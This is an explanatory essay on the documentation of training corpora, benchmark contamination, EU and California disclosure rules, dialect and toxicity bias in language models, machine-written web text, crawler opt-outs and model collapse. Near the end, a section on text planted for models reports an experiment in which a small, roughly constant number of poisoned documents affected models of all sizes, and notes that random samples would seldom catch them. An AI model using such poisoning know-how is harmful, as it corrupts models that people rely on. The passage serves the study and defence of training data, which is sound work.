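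On the other hand, very little of the text was in the wrong language. When Dahir checked the combined Somali text from HPLT and two other sources, only 0.21% of the documents failed the language test. This is much better than the worst corpora of 2022, though the result covers only one language. Language identification is still uneven. On a small test with 40 Somali lines, one common program scored 0.14 for Somali, where 1 is perfect, and another scored 0.88.

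### How benchmark questions enter a corpus

Auditors also search corpora for benchmark questions, the test items developers use to compare models. These questions usually end up in corpora by accident. Many test makers take passages from Wikipedia or news sites, which crawlers copy anyway. Others publish the whole test online, and people then discuss the questions on forums. Dodge and colleagues looked for exact matches in C4 and distinguished pages that held only a question from pages that also gave the answer. For tests in which a model must write something, such as a summary, between 2% and 25% of the expected answers appeared in C4, depending on the test.

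A common method is to list every run of 13 words in the tests and search the corpus for each one, though a match may come from a famous quotation that has nothing to do with a test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports such a search of 630 million documents from DCLM, in which about 820,000, or 0.13%, matched. *FLUX* (2026) describes a check of about 62 million documents against nine tests with a different program, which flagged 243 documents, or 0.0004%. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, but the two checks used different corpora, tests and definitions of a match.

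Even a tiny share of a corpus can contain some of a test's questions. In the FLUX check, 117 documents overlapped with 322 items from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 test questions. If those items were all different test questions, 0.0002% of the corpus's documents overlapped with about 2% of the exam.

Searches for matching words also miss a great deal. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that translated questions can escape them. Its own procedure removed a document only if the matching words occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. This presumably keeps ordinary phrases from triggering removal, but it could also leave in a question that ten websites had copied. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that exact matching overlooks paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data.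 A count near zero therefore shows only that there are few word-for-word copies. Counting matches also doesn't measure how far the leaks raise models' scores.

### Could anyone document 5.9 trillion tokens?

If thorough documentation means reading all the text, the 2021 remedy is very strict. Olmo 3's training mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens, or 4.4 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need roughly 34,000 years to finish it. At the same speed, a hundred people each reading 2,000 hours a year could finish three billion words in a year, slightly less than the text used to train BERT in 2018. Developers who insisted on reading everything would have had to stop at about that size.

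The rule is much easier to follow for a small corpus. Dahir's finished Somali collection has about 303 million words, which ten people could read in a year. Dahir processed all of it on a laptop in about an hour.

A documentation budget could also pay for samples and automated searches, since Bender and colleagues do not say that someone must read every page. Random samples work well for measuring common faults but can easily miss rare material. If 17% of a corpus has a visible fault, a random sample of 1,000 documents will usually give an estimate within two or three percentage points. Deas and colleagues' classifier, however, labelled only 0.007% of RedPajama as African American Language. The probability of finding at least one such document in a sample of 1,000 is 1 − (1 − 0.00007)^1000, or about 7%, and an auditor would need a sample of about 43,000 for a 95% chance.

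Finding nothing in a sample is also weak evidence of absence. If 1,000 randomly chosen documents contain no examples of something, its true share could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or more than nine million pages in a collection of 3.15 billion. Random samples are even worse at revealing duplicates. Even if every page in that collection had exactly one duplicate, only about one in 6,000 samples of 1,000 pages would include a matching pair.

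A computer can find duplicates by comparing codes for the whole corpus, and it can find every occurrence of a name or phrase, but someone has to choose what to look for. Bender and colleagues make this point about testing models for prejudice, because auditors need to know in advance which social groups matter, and most start from categories in American law. The same problem affects corpus searches, since an auditor who has never heard of a group's slang won't search for it. A classifier trained to recognise the slang will make mistakes that may outnumber the real examples, as with rare languages.

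These tools weaken the claim that a large corpus is impossible to document after it is built. In 2021 it was reasonable to think nobody could search trillions of words, but researchers now do so routinely. The remaining documentation debt consists of facts that were never in the text, such as who wrote a page, whether they would have agreed to its use, and why a developer included it.

### Tracing an output to the training text

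An open corpus also makes it possible to search the training text for the wording of a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Liu, Blanton and colleagues, describes the Allen Institute for AI's tool for doing this. The tool searches the full training text of the institute's Olmo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model at the time, and returns results in a few seconds.

The search is fast because the software prepares an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. About 42 steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions. For every answer, the program finds the longest runs of words in it that also occur in the corpus and keeps those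 made of the least common words. It then shows the user some of the documents that contain them, starting with those that best fit the conversation.

A user who doubts a date or a quotation can use the tool to check whether the same words appeared in the training text, and on what kind of page. But a match does not prove that the model got the phrase from that document, because the tool finds only exact matches and hundreds of other pages may have stated the same thing in different words. The tool also requires the complete corpus. The leading companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't trace their models' answers or repeat any of the audits above on their data.

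### What companies have to disclose

Before the new disclosure laws, most of what the public learned about training data came from companies' own descriptions. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, which lists, among other sources, a category that could cover almost anything: "other datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business operations".

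Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average in the latest edition, from December 2025, was 41, or 40 according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It was 58 a year earlier, but part of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter. Companies also became less cooperative, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit their own report, down from 74%. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

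Training data remained one of the weakest areas. Companies that let people download their models scored better on average, but DeepSeek got only 32 points and Alibaba 26. A downloadable model consists of parameters, which don't include a list of the texts it was trained on.

The European Union now requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that covers public and private datasets, crawled pages, users' data and synthetic text. According to PYMNTS, they must also name the top 10% of the web domains they copied from, by amount of data, or 5% for small firms. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls this a "common minimal baseline". The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. WilmerHale's *European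 Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but that the Commission will not audit the content itself. A company that completed the form badly could therefore face consequences only if someone complained or an expert panel raised an alert.

Compliance was poor at first. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It assessed the five documents that could be found, using up to 242 questions for each. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss open model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about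 public data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled this document as its official summary, so the comparison may be unfair. The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, and nobody compared the answers with the training data.

More companies have complied since then. By mid-2026, Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, had found them for eleven models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. When enforcement began on August 2, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* listed many more. The lab, where two of the January study's three authors work, found the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by chance, on separate pages. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests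 for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24.

California has had its own law since January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" on twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early summaries vague. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data and material from users and human labellers. Copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included.

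### Why companies keep their data secret

xAI has sued to stop the California law. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the arguments. The company says that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets, since even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. The state answers that it wants only general descriptions, which help people compare products and see where biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later.

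The trade-secret argument is plausible for detailed recipes. Olmo 3's developers trained many small models to find a good mixture of topics, and a competitor could avoid that expense by copying the mixture. The argument is less convincing for a general list of sources, because every developer already knows about Common Crawl and Wikipedia. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, companies that sell mainly to other businesses tend to be more open, perhaps because their customers insist on it.

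Orr argues that copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to reveal as little as possible about their training data, since a list of sources could be used as evidence against them. That reason doesn't justify the secrecy to the writers concerned, who need the same list to find out whether they have a claim.

Some companies may not know what their training data contains. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that developers would struggle to assemble records for models that had changed over time or used large amounts of scraped text, and that those using other people's datasets might be unable to check licences or identify personal data. This documentation debt is a weak excuse for new models, because developers can keep records from the first day of collection.

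Some critics think the new laws require the wrong information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that the rules fall short of their aims. Orr wants companies to explain their decisions as well as list their data, including decisions such as which pages a crawler visits first and why a developer chose a certain filter. A complete inventory would show that African American Language was missing from a corpus, but not whether anyone had noticed or decided that it didn't matter.

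## How prejudice and error pass from the text into the model

The critics' third claim is that the faults of the text pass into the model, which even a complete inventory of the corpus would not settle. Factual errors can pass into the model in the same way as prejudice, although models also state falsehoods that appear on no web page. The process begins in pretraining, where the penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus.

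### How decoding exaggerates an imbalance

Suppose that 80% of the sentences that reveal a surgeon's gender in a corpus refer to a man. A model that fits this corpus well will give "he" four times the probability of "she". The output also depends on decoding, which is how the software picks each token from these probabilities. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 80% of the surgeons in the output will be men, as in the corpus, but if it always picks the most probable token, all of them will be men.

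Much software works between these extremes. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, which makes 94% of the surgeons men. Another method, nucleus sampling, keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach a chosen total probability, such as 90%. At that setting, an 80–20 split is unchanged, but a 95–5 split becomes 100–0. Decoding can therefore remove a minority from the output even when the model has learned its frequency correctly.

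The probabilities a model assigns to words also depend on the prompt. A corpus mixes medical journals with abusive forums, and the model learns which words go with which kind of page. It may rarely produce abuse until a prompt resembles the start of an abusive page.

### The evidence of 2020

Bender and colleagues based this claim on earlier experiments. In one, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (*RealToxicityPrompts*, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each in half. Five models, including GPT-3, then continued each opening 25 times. Perspective, a widely used classifier, estimated the probability that a text was "toxic", meaning roughly rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the harmless openings.

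That result sounds worse than it is. It counts the worst of 25 continuations of each prompt, so a 2.7% risk per continuation would produce it if the risk were the same for every prompt. The prompts also weren't typical, because the researchers chose equal numbers of sentences from four levels of toxicity. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 21,744 of the openings used as prompts were toxic themselves, so over a third of the 77,272 "harmless" prompts must have been the beginnings of toxic sentences.

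A training experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the text was responsible. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents in one version and on toxic documents in another. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless prompts. The share fell to 23% in the first version and rose to 77% in the second. Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of slurs and swearwords only lowered the share to 43%. Perspective also rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's original corpus as toxic. People had shared at least 63,000 of the corpus's documents on forums that Reddit has banned or restricted.

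The critics' other main example concerns disability. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "a deaf person is ___", then used a second program to rate the ten most probable words as positive or negative. Most phrases that mentioned a disability produced more negative words than phrases that did not. Looking for a cause, the researchers found that words about homelessness, guns and drugs were unusually common in online comments about mental illness. The comments came from a separate dataset, so they are evidence of how people write about mental illness but don't show where BERT got its associations.

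### What post-training changes

These experiments used models without the post-training that chatbots now receive. In post-training, raters mark down insulting replies, which makes such replies less probable, but raters can only correct what they notice. They can reject a racist joke, but a suggestion to apply for work as a cook looks harmless unless they see that the model suggests better jobs to people who say the same things in another dialect. Ziems and colleagues also point out that project managers and clients, rather than raters, often decide which values the ratings should favour.

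In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for this less visible kind of prejudice. They adapted the "matched guise" method from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They replaced the recordings with 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each paired with a translation into mainstream English. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", which was translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They inserted each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

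One can compare the two versions by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between an adjective's probability after the dialect text and its probability after the translation. Zero means the dialect made no difference, and 0.69 means it doubled the probability. The prompts never mentioned race, and the meaning stayed the same, so any consistent difference must come from the form of the language. A second comparison, using unrelated tweets in each variety, gave similar results overall.

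The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took the adjectives from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect most resembled the answers from 1933 and were, on average, more negative than those in any of the studies. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant".

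The dialect also affected judgments about jobs and crime. The models associated mainstream English most strongly with occupations such as professor, psychologist and economist, and African American Language with cook, soldier and guard, as well as with music and comedy. Across occupations, the strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American Language and 62.1% for mainstream English. In prompts where the defendant had committed murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively.

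A real case file or job application would contain much more information than one tweet, and that information might outweigh the dialect. These averages also combine GPT-4 with models as old and small as GPT-2. Still, the differences run in the same direction in nearly all the models. A general bias against non-standard English doesn't explain them, since tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text failed to account for the stereotypes.

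Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. The gap between stated and covert attitudes therefore grew because the stated ones improved. Larger models also showed less stated prejudice and more covert prejudice. The feedback test compared only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways, but the result is as expected if raters correct only the prejudice they can see.

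The researchers suspect that the covert prejudice comes from web text that encodes stereotypes, including parodies of the dialect. The suspicion is reasonable, since Deas and colleagues' annotators saw stereotypes in some of C4's dialect texts, although they rarely agreed on which ones. Neither team trained a model without such text to see whether the prejudice disappeared, so the causal evidence is weaker for dialect prejudice than for toxic language.

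### Tests of newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, each of which had a version in African American Language and a version in another variety of English. On average, they rated the African American Language versions as professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, and their writers as hireable 31 points less often and intelligent 18 points less often. All 19 models rated these writers as hireable less often, and 16 rated them as intelligent less often.

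Whether a text sounds professional depends partly on convention, and many human readers would probably judge it the same way. The judgments of intelligence are harder to excuse. The gaps may differ in size in ordinary writing, because the test of introductions used only 15 pairs of texts, into which Törnberg had systematically inserted features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had found that more such features produce stronger stereotypes.

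In a second experiment, the texts differed only in the person's first name, and the prejudice in hiring reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, whereas studies of human employers usually find the opposite. Törnberg thinks developers overcorrected the form of discrimination that auditors check most often. Other stereotypes remained, though most were weak. Models were 1.2 points more likely to judge the person described as aggressive if the name was Black, and the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Black names also lowered ratings of self-discipline by 6 points.

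Dialect may matter more when a program ranks people against each other. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI to score tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, first one at a time and then in pairs. They measured the gap between the two dialect versions of the tweets as the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The gap in ratings of articulateness was already between 0.59 and 0.69 when the models saw one tweet at a time. Showing the tweets in pairs widened most of the gaps, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek's model, but other versions of Meta's model did not consistently follow this pattern.

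Telling the models which tweet was in African American Language often widened the gap further. The stated attitudes in the 2024 study were favourable, but that study named a group of people rather than a way of writing, and developers have presumably worked harder on how models treat named groups. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Meta's model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, which reduced the gap for about half of the traits and increased it for others.

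The evidence on housing is weaker. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) had ten open models assess possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American Language than after mainstream English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. These effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue, which the researchers tested for comparison. With Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable by about the same amount, which suggests confusion more than a stereotype. Other results are harder to attribute to noise. In the tenant test, "corrupt" was 68% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, which fits a familiar prejudice about Nigerians.

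### Dialects and languages that models predict poorly

Abdullah and Orji also measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction penalty. A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally probable tokens.

| Variety | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 |
| Mainstream American English | 71 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 |
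| African American Language | 243 |

The varieties with the highest perplexity also attracted the most negative adjectives, but a comparison of four varieties can't establish that one causes the other. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may be why the formal ones were easier to predict than American tweets. Better prediction doesn't necessarily reduce prejudice. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models predicted African American Language better but associated it with worse traits. In a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, which Abdullah and Orji cite, GPT-4 processed minority varieties of English more accurately than its predecessor but produced more stereotypes in reply.

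Poor prediction can also lead software to change what people write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets that began in African American Language. The models tended to favour a continuation in mainstream English over one in the same dialect, and double negatives, as in "ain't nobody", produced the strongest effect. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Someone can prefer a chatbot that replies in mainstream English and still not want software to rewrite their own messages. When the models labelled whole tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the label differed between the dialect and mainstream versions for 15% to 53% of tweets, depending on the model. Another model had written the translations, so some labels may have changed because the meaning did. For Google's Gemma 3, a stricter test designed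 to exclude such cases raised agreement between the labels only from 85% to 87%.

Whole languages face the same shortage on a larger scale. Bender and colleagues noted that only 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, and that over 90% of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers, had little or no support from language technology. Research they cite suggests that training one model on many languages is a partial remedy. A multilingual version of BERT performed unevenly across its 104 languages, but for four languages with little text it was better at analysing grammar and finding names than models trained on a comparable amount of text in that language alone, evidently because it had learned from the other languages. Models designed for a single language still generally beat it across 29 tasks. These results all predate chatbots and are a poor guide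 to the size of the gap today.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep some toxic text in training data, although removing it might seem the obvious way to avoid toxic models. They trained a series of models with about a billion parameters on the same amount of text from C4, and added between 0% and 25% from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. As expected, the models with more 4chan text wrote more toxic continuations. The researchers then tried several methods of correcting the models and used Perspective to score the results from 0 to 100.

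| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. The researchers first trained simple classifiers to use those numbers to tell toxic text from other text. A classifier's weights give a direction along which the two kinds of text differ. As the model writes, the software shifts the numbers along that direction, away from the toxic end.

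Li and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that a model trained on few toxic examples does not represent toxicity separately from other concepts. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal space, and these overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap |*v* · *w*| between its direction *v* and the direction *w* of any other concept, where both have length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. If *N* directions share *M* dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)), or 0.43 for twelve directions in four dimensions. In a toy model of that size, adding examples of a rare pattern made its direction less entangled. If the same happens with toxicity,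 developers can steer a model away from it with less effect on anything else.

Steering somewhat damages a model's ordinary predictions, and the same strength damaged the two models to different degrees, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar prediction penalties. Strong steering of the C4 model gave a toxicity of 19.8 with a penalty of 2.88, while medium steering of the mixed model gave a toxicity of 8.2 with a penalty of 2.85. The mixed model's advantage was largest at about 10% toxic text and shrank beyond that. With training on example answers, a common kind of post-training, the advantage was under two points.

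Earlier experiments on filtering gave partly similar results. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and others in which removing toxic pages made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Gehman and colleagues, however, had made GPT-2 much less toxic by training it further on non-toxic text. The two findings are compatible, because filtered text makes a model both less likely to write abuse and less able to identify it. Filtering is therefore more useful when a developer plans little correction afterwards. The 2025 experiment used small models and text from a single forum, 4chan, where abuse is blatant. It is unclear whether the same approach would work for covert prejudice, which is much harder to label.

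### What a bias test can miss

Bias tests, like corpus searches, can find only what an auditor thinks to look for. Bender and colleagues also warned that the programs that score the output are themselves biased. Hutchinson and colleagues found that one such program, Perspective, gave "I am a tall person" a toxicity score of 0.03 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44. The effect was smaller in ordinary sentences. Replacing "he" or "she" with respectful phrases for disabled people in 1,000 Reddit sentences raised the score by only 0.007 on average.

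Such errors matter more when developers use the toxicity score as a target, since a model could lower it by never mentioning deaf people. They matter less when researchers use the same classifier to compare two versions of a model, because many of the errors affect both. Gehman and colleagues' ratings matched Perspective's on about 80% of a sample of GPT-2's texts. That agreement is too low to make a small difference reliable, but their two versions of GPT-2 were 54 points apart.

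Bender and colleagues also doubt that a neutral standard exists. They cite research in which men and women differed significantly over what counts as sexual harassment online, and the #MeToo movement has since changed many people's views. Any threshold a developer chooses will match only some people's views.

Defenders can reply that imperfect tests have still led to better models, and Törnberg's results on names support them if his explanation is right. Researchers had tested for discrimination by name for years, and by 2026 no model in his sample rated Black applicants as less hireable because of their names. But the models still penalised a dialect that fewer people had tested, which supports the critics. Auditors have since widened their categories, as the studies of dialect and of Nigerian varieties show, but someone still has to suspect a particular prejudice before testing for it.

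### Value-lock

Some prejudice enters a model because its training text is old, a risk that Bender and colleagues call value-lock. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote about police shootings sooner and in more detail, and revised articles on earlier cases. In 2021 the researchers doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with such changes. They suggested that further training on carefully chosen recent text might help.

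They seem to have underestimated how often companies would release new models. OpenAI alone had released eight of the models in Törnberg's sample within about fifteen months, although a new release doesn't always involve new pretraining. Many chatbots can also search the web and add current pages to the prompt, so they can use a term that didn't exist when their training ended. But searching doesn't change the model's parameters, and a new corpus usually still contains old pages. Olmo 3's web text runs from 2013 to 2024, so it can include both older and newer ways of describing an event.

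Hofmann and colleagues' findings suggest that newer text would not be enough. The covert stereotypes in the models they tested were closest to those of 1933, although people wrote most of the web text in the corpora many decades later, so old attitudes evidently survive in recent writing. The models' stated attitudes were closest to the survey answers from 2012, and post-training had made these attitudes more favourable. Post-training can also cause value-lock, because a model keeps the standards of the people who wrote its rating guidelines until the company trains it again.

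## How the web is changing as a source of text

Bender and colleagues suggested recent text as a remedy for value-lock, but the web has changed since 2021. Language models have written many recent pages. More site owners refuse the crawlers that collect training text, and some people publish pages hoping to influence future models.

### How much of the web machines write

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

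| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with machine text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the fewest links | 27.5% |

Sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, account for nearly four fifths of the increase. Quality filters won't necessarily remove the machine-written text on these sites. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained largely on chatbot answers, so it may even give higher scores to pages that resemble them.

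These figures come from detectors, programs trained to tell human from machine writing, and detectors make mistakes. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of machine-written pages, wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, and flags a share *r* of all pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For example, if *s* is 72%, *f* is 4.5% and the detector flags 20% of pages, the true share is about 23%.

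Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. To estimate false alarms, they ran their main detector on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any machine text. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages, but 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. On labelled test texts, it caught about 72% of machine writing in English and only 36% in other languages. More than half of the non-English web pages were in languages missing from the test texts, so the 17% figure is much less certain than the English one. They also ran a second detector on the English and mixed pages, but by their own estimate it did little better than chance. Their overall result therefore depends mostly on one program, and its stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% looks too narrow.

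Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure from a simpler count in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They ran the same detector on English pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. They did not correct for errors, but a correction with *s* at 72% would raise the figure only to about 13%. They seem to have set the detector more strictly, since it flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021. A strict setting misses more machine text, especially text that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much AI editing makes a page count as AI-written.

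Newer web pages contain more machine-generated text than older ones. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of it on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, the Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random selection. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a sample from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of the English-language websites newly published by mid-2025 as machine-written or machine-assisted. The two results agree well, but both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, and may share its errors.

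Detectors are far less reliable for judging a single text. If 6% of a site's pages are machine-written, as on university and government sites, about half of the pages flagged by a detector with the English error rates above would be human-written. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

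Dolezal and colleagues also found that machine-written pages were on average 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages, and more cheerful in tone. They did not find significantly more false statements in months with more machine text, but with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a modest effect. Three quarters of the Americans they surveyed, however, believed that false statements had become more common as machine text spread.

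### Sites that refuse crawlers

Site owners can tell crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* cites research in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an audit of common training corpora in which these restrictions covered almost no text in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

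Most websites still don't opt out of AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. Using a random sample from Slovakia's full register of web addresses, Lawenda estimated that such lists miss about a third of the country's opt-outs for this reason.

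The sites that block AI crawlers are often ones developers would want. Lawenda cites a survey in which 48% of the leading news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects these files and does nothing else will collect a worse selection of news than the web contains. Large companies can make up for this by paying publishers for licences, but a university or small laboratory may be unable to afford them.

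An opt-out does not always express the site owner's wishes. Shop platforms and hosting companies write robots.txt files for their customers, and these default settings account for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. When a company turns the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites have it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to turn it on themselves. A missing opt-out is therefore poor evidence that a writer agreed to the use of their text.

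Blocking AI crawlers also has drawbacks. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of classified crawler requests come from programs with several uses, so a site that blocks training may also vanish from search results. Sites also can't use robots.txt to separate crawling for a company's purposes from crawling for research, and publishers angry at the companies often block archives too. Among the sites Lawenda studied that blocked AI crawlers by name, between 18% and 53%, depending on the country, also blocked Common Crawl, the main source for open corpora that outsiders can inspect.

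### Text planted for models

Pages written to influence models are harder to count, because a page's text may not reveal its purpose. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) compare these pages with the content farms and troll farms that people built to mislead search engines and social networks. Google responded by ranking such pages lower, and DuckDuckGo removed them. Language models let people produce the same kind of material on a much larger scale.

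In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment in which a small number of documents planted in the training data could affect a model. The number needed was roughly the same for models of different sizes, even though larger models train on more text. If the number stays constant, adding ordinary text to a corpus does not reduce the danger.

Random sampling is also unlikely to find so few documents. If 300 of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web pages were planted, a sample of 1,000 pages would include one about once in 10,000 attempts. However, a planted page has to pass the same selection as any other, and Olmo 3's developers discarded 79 of every 80 documents.

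### Model collapse, step by step

Training a model on the output of earlier models can cause what Shumailov and colleagues call model collapse. The model first loses rare content, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original text.

Sampling alone can start the process. If a word makes up 2% of a text, the probability that it is missing from a random sample of 100 words is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the word is missing, a model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will never write it, and neither will any later model that learns only from that model's output.

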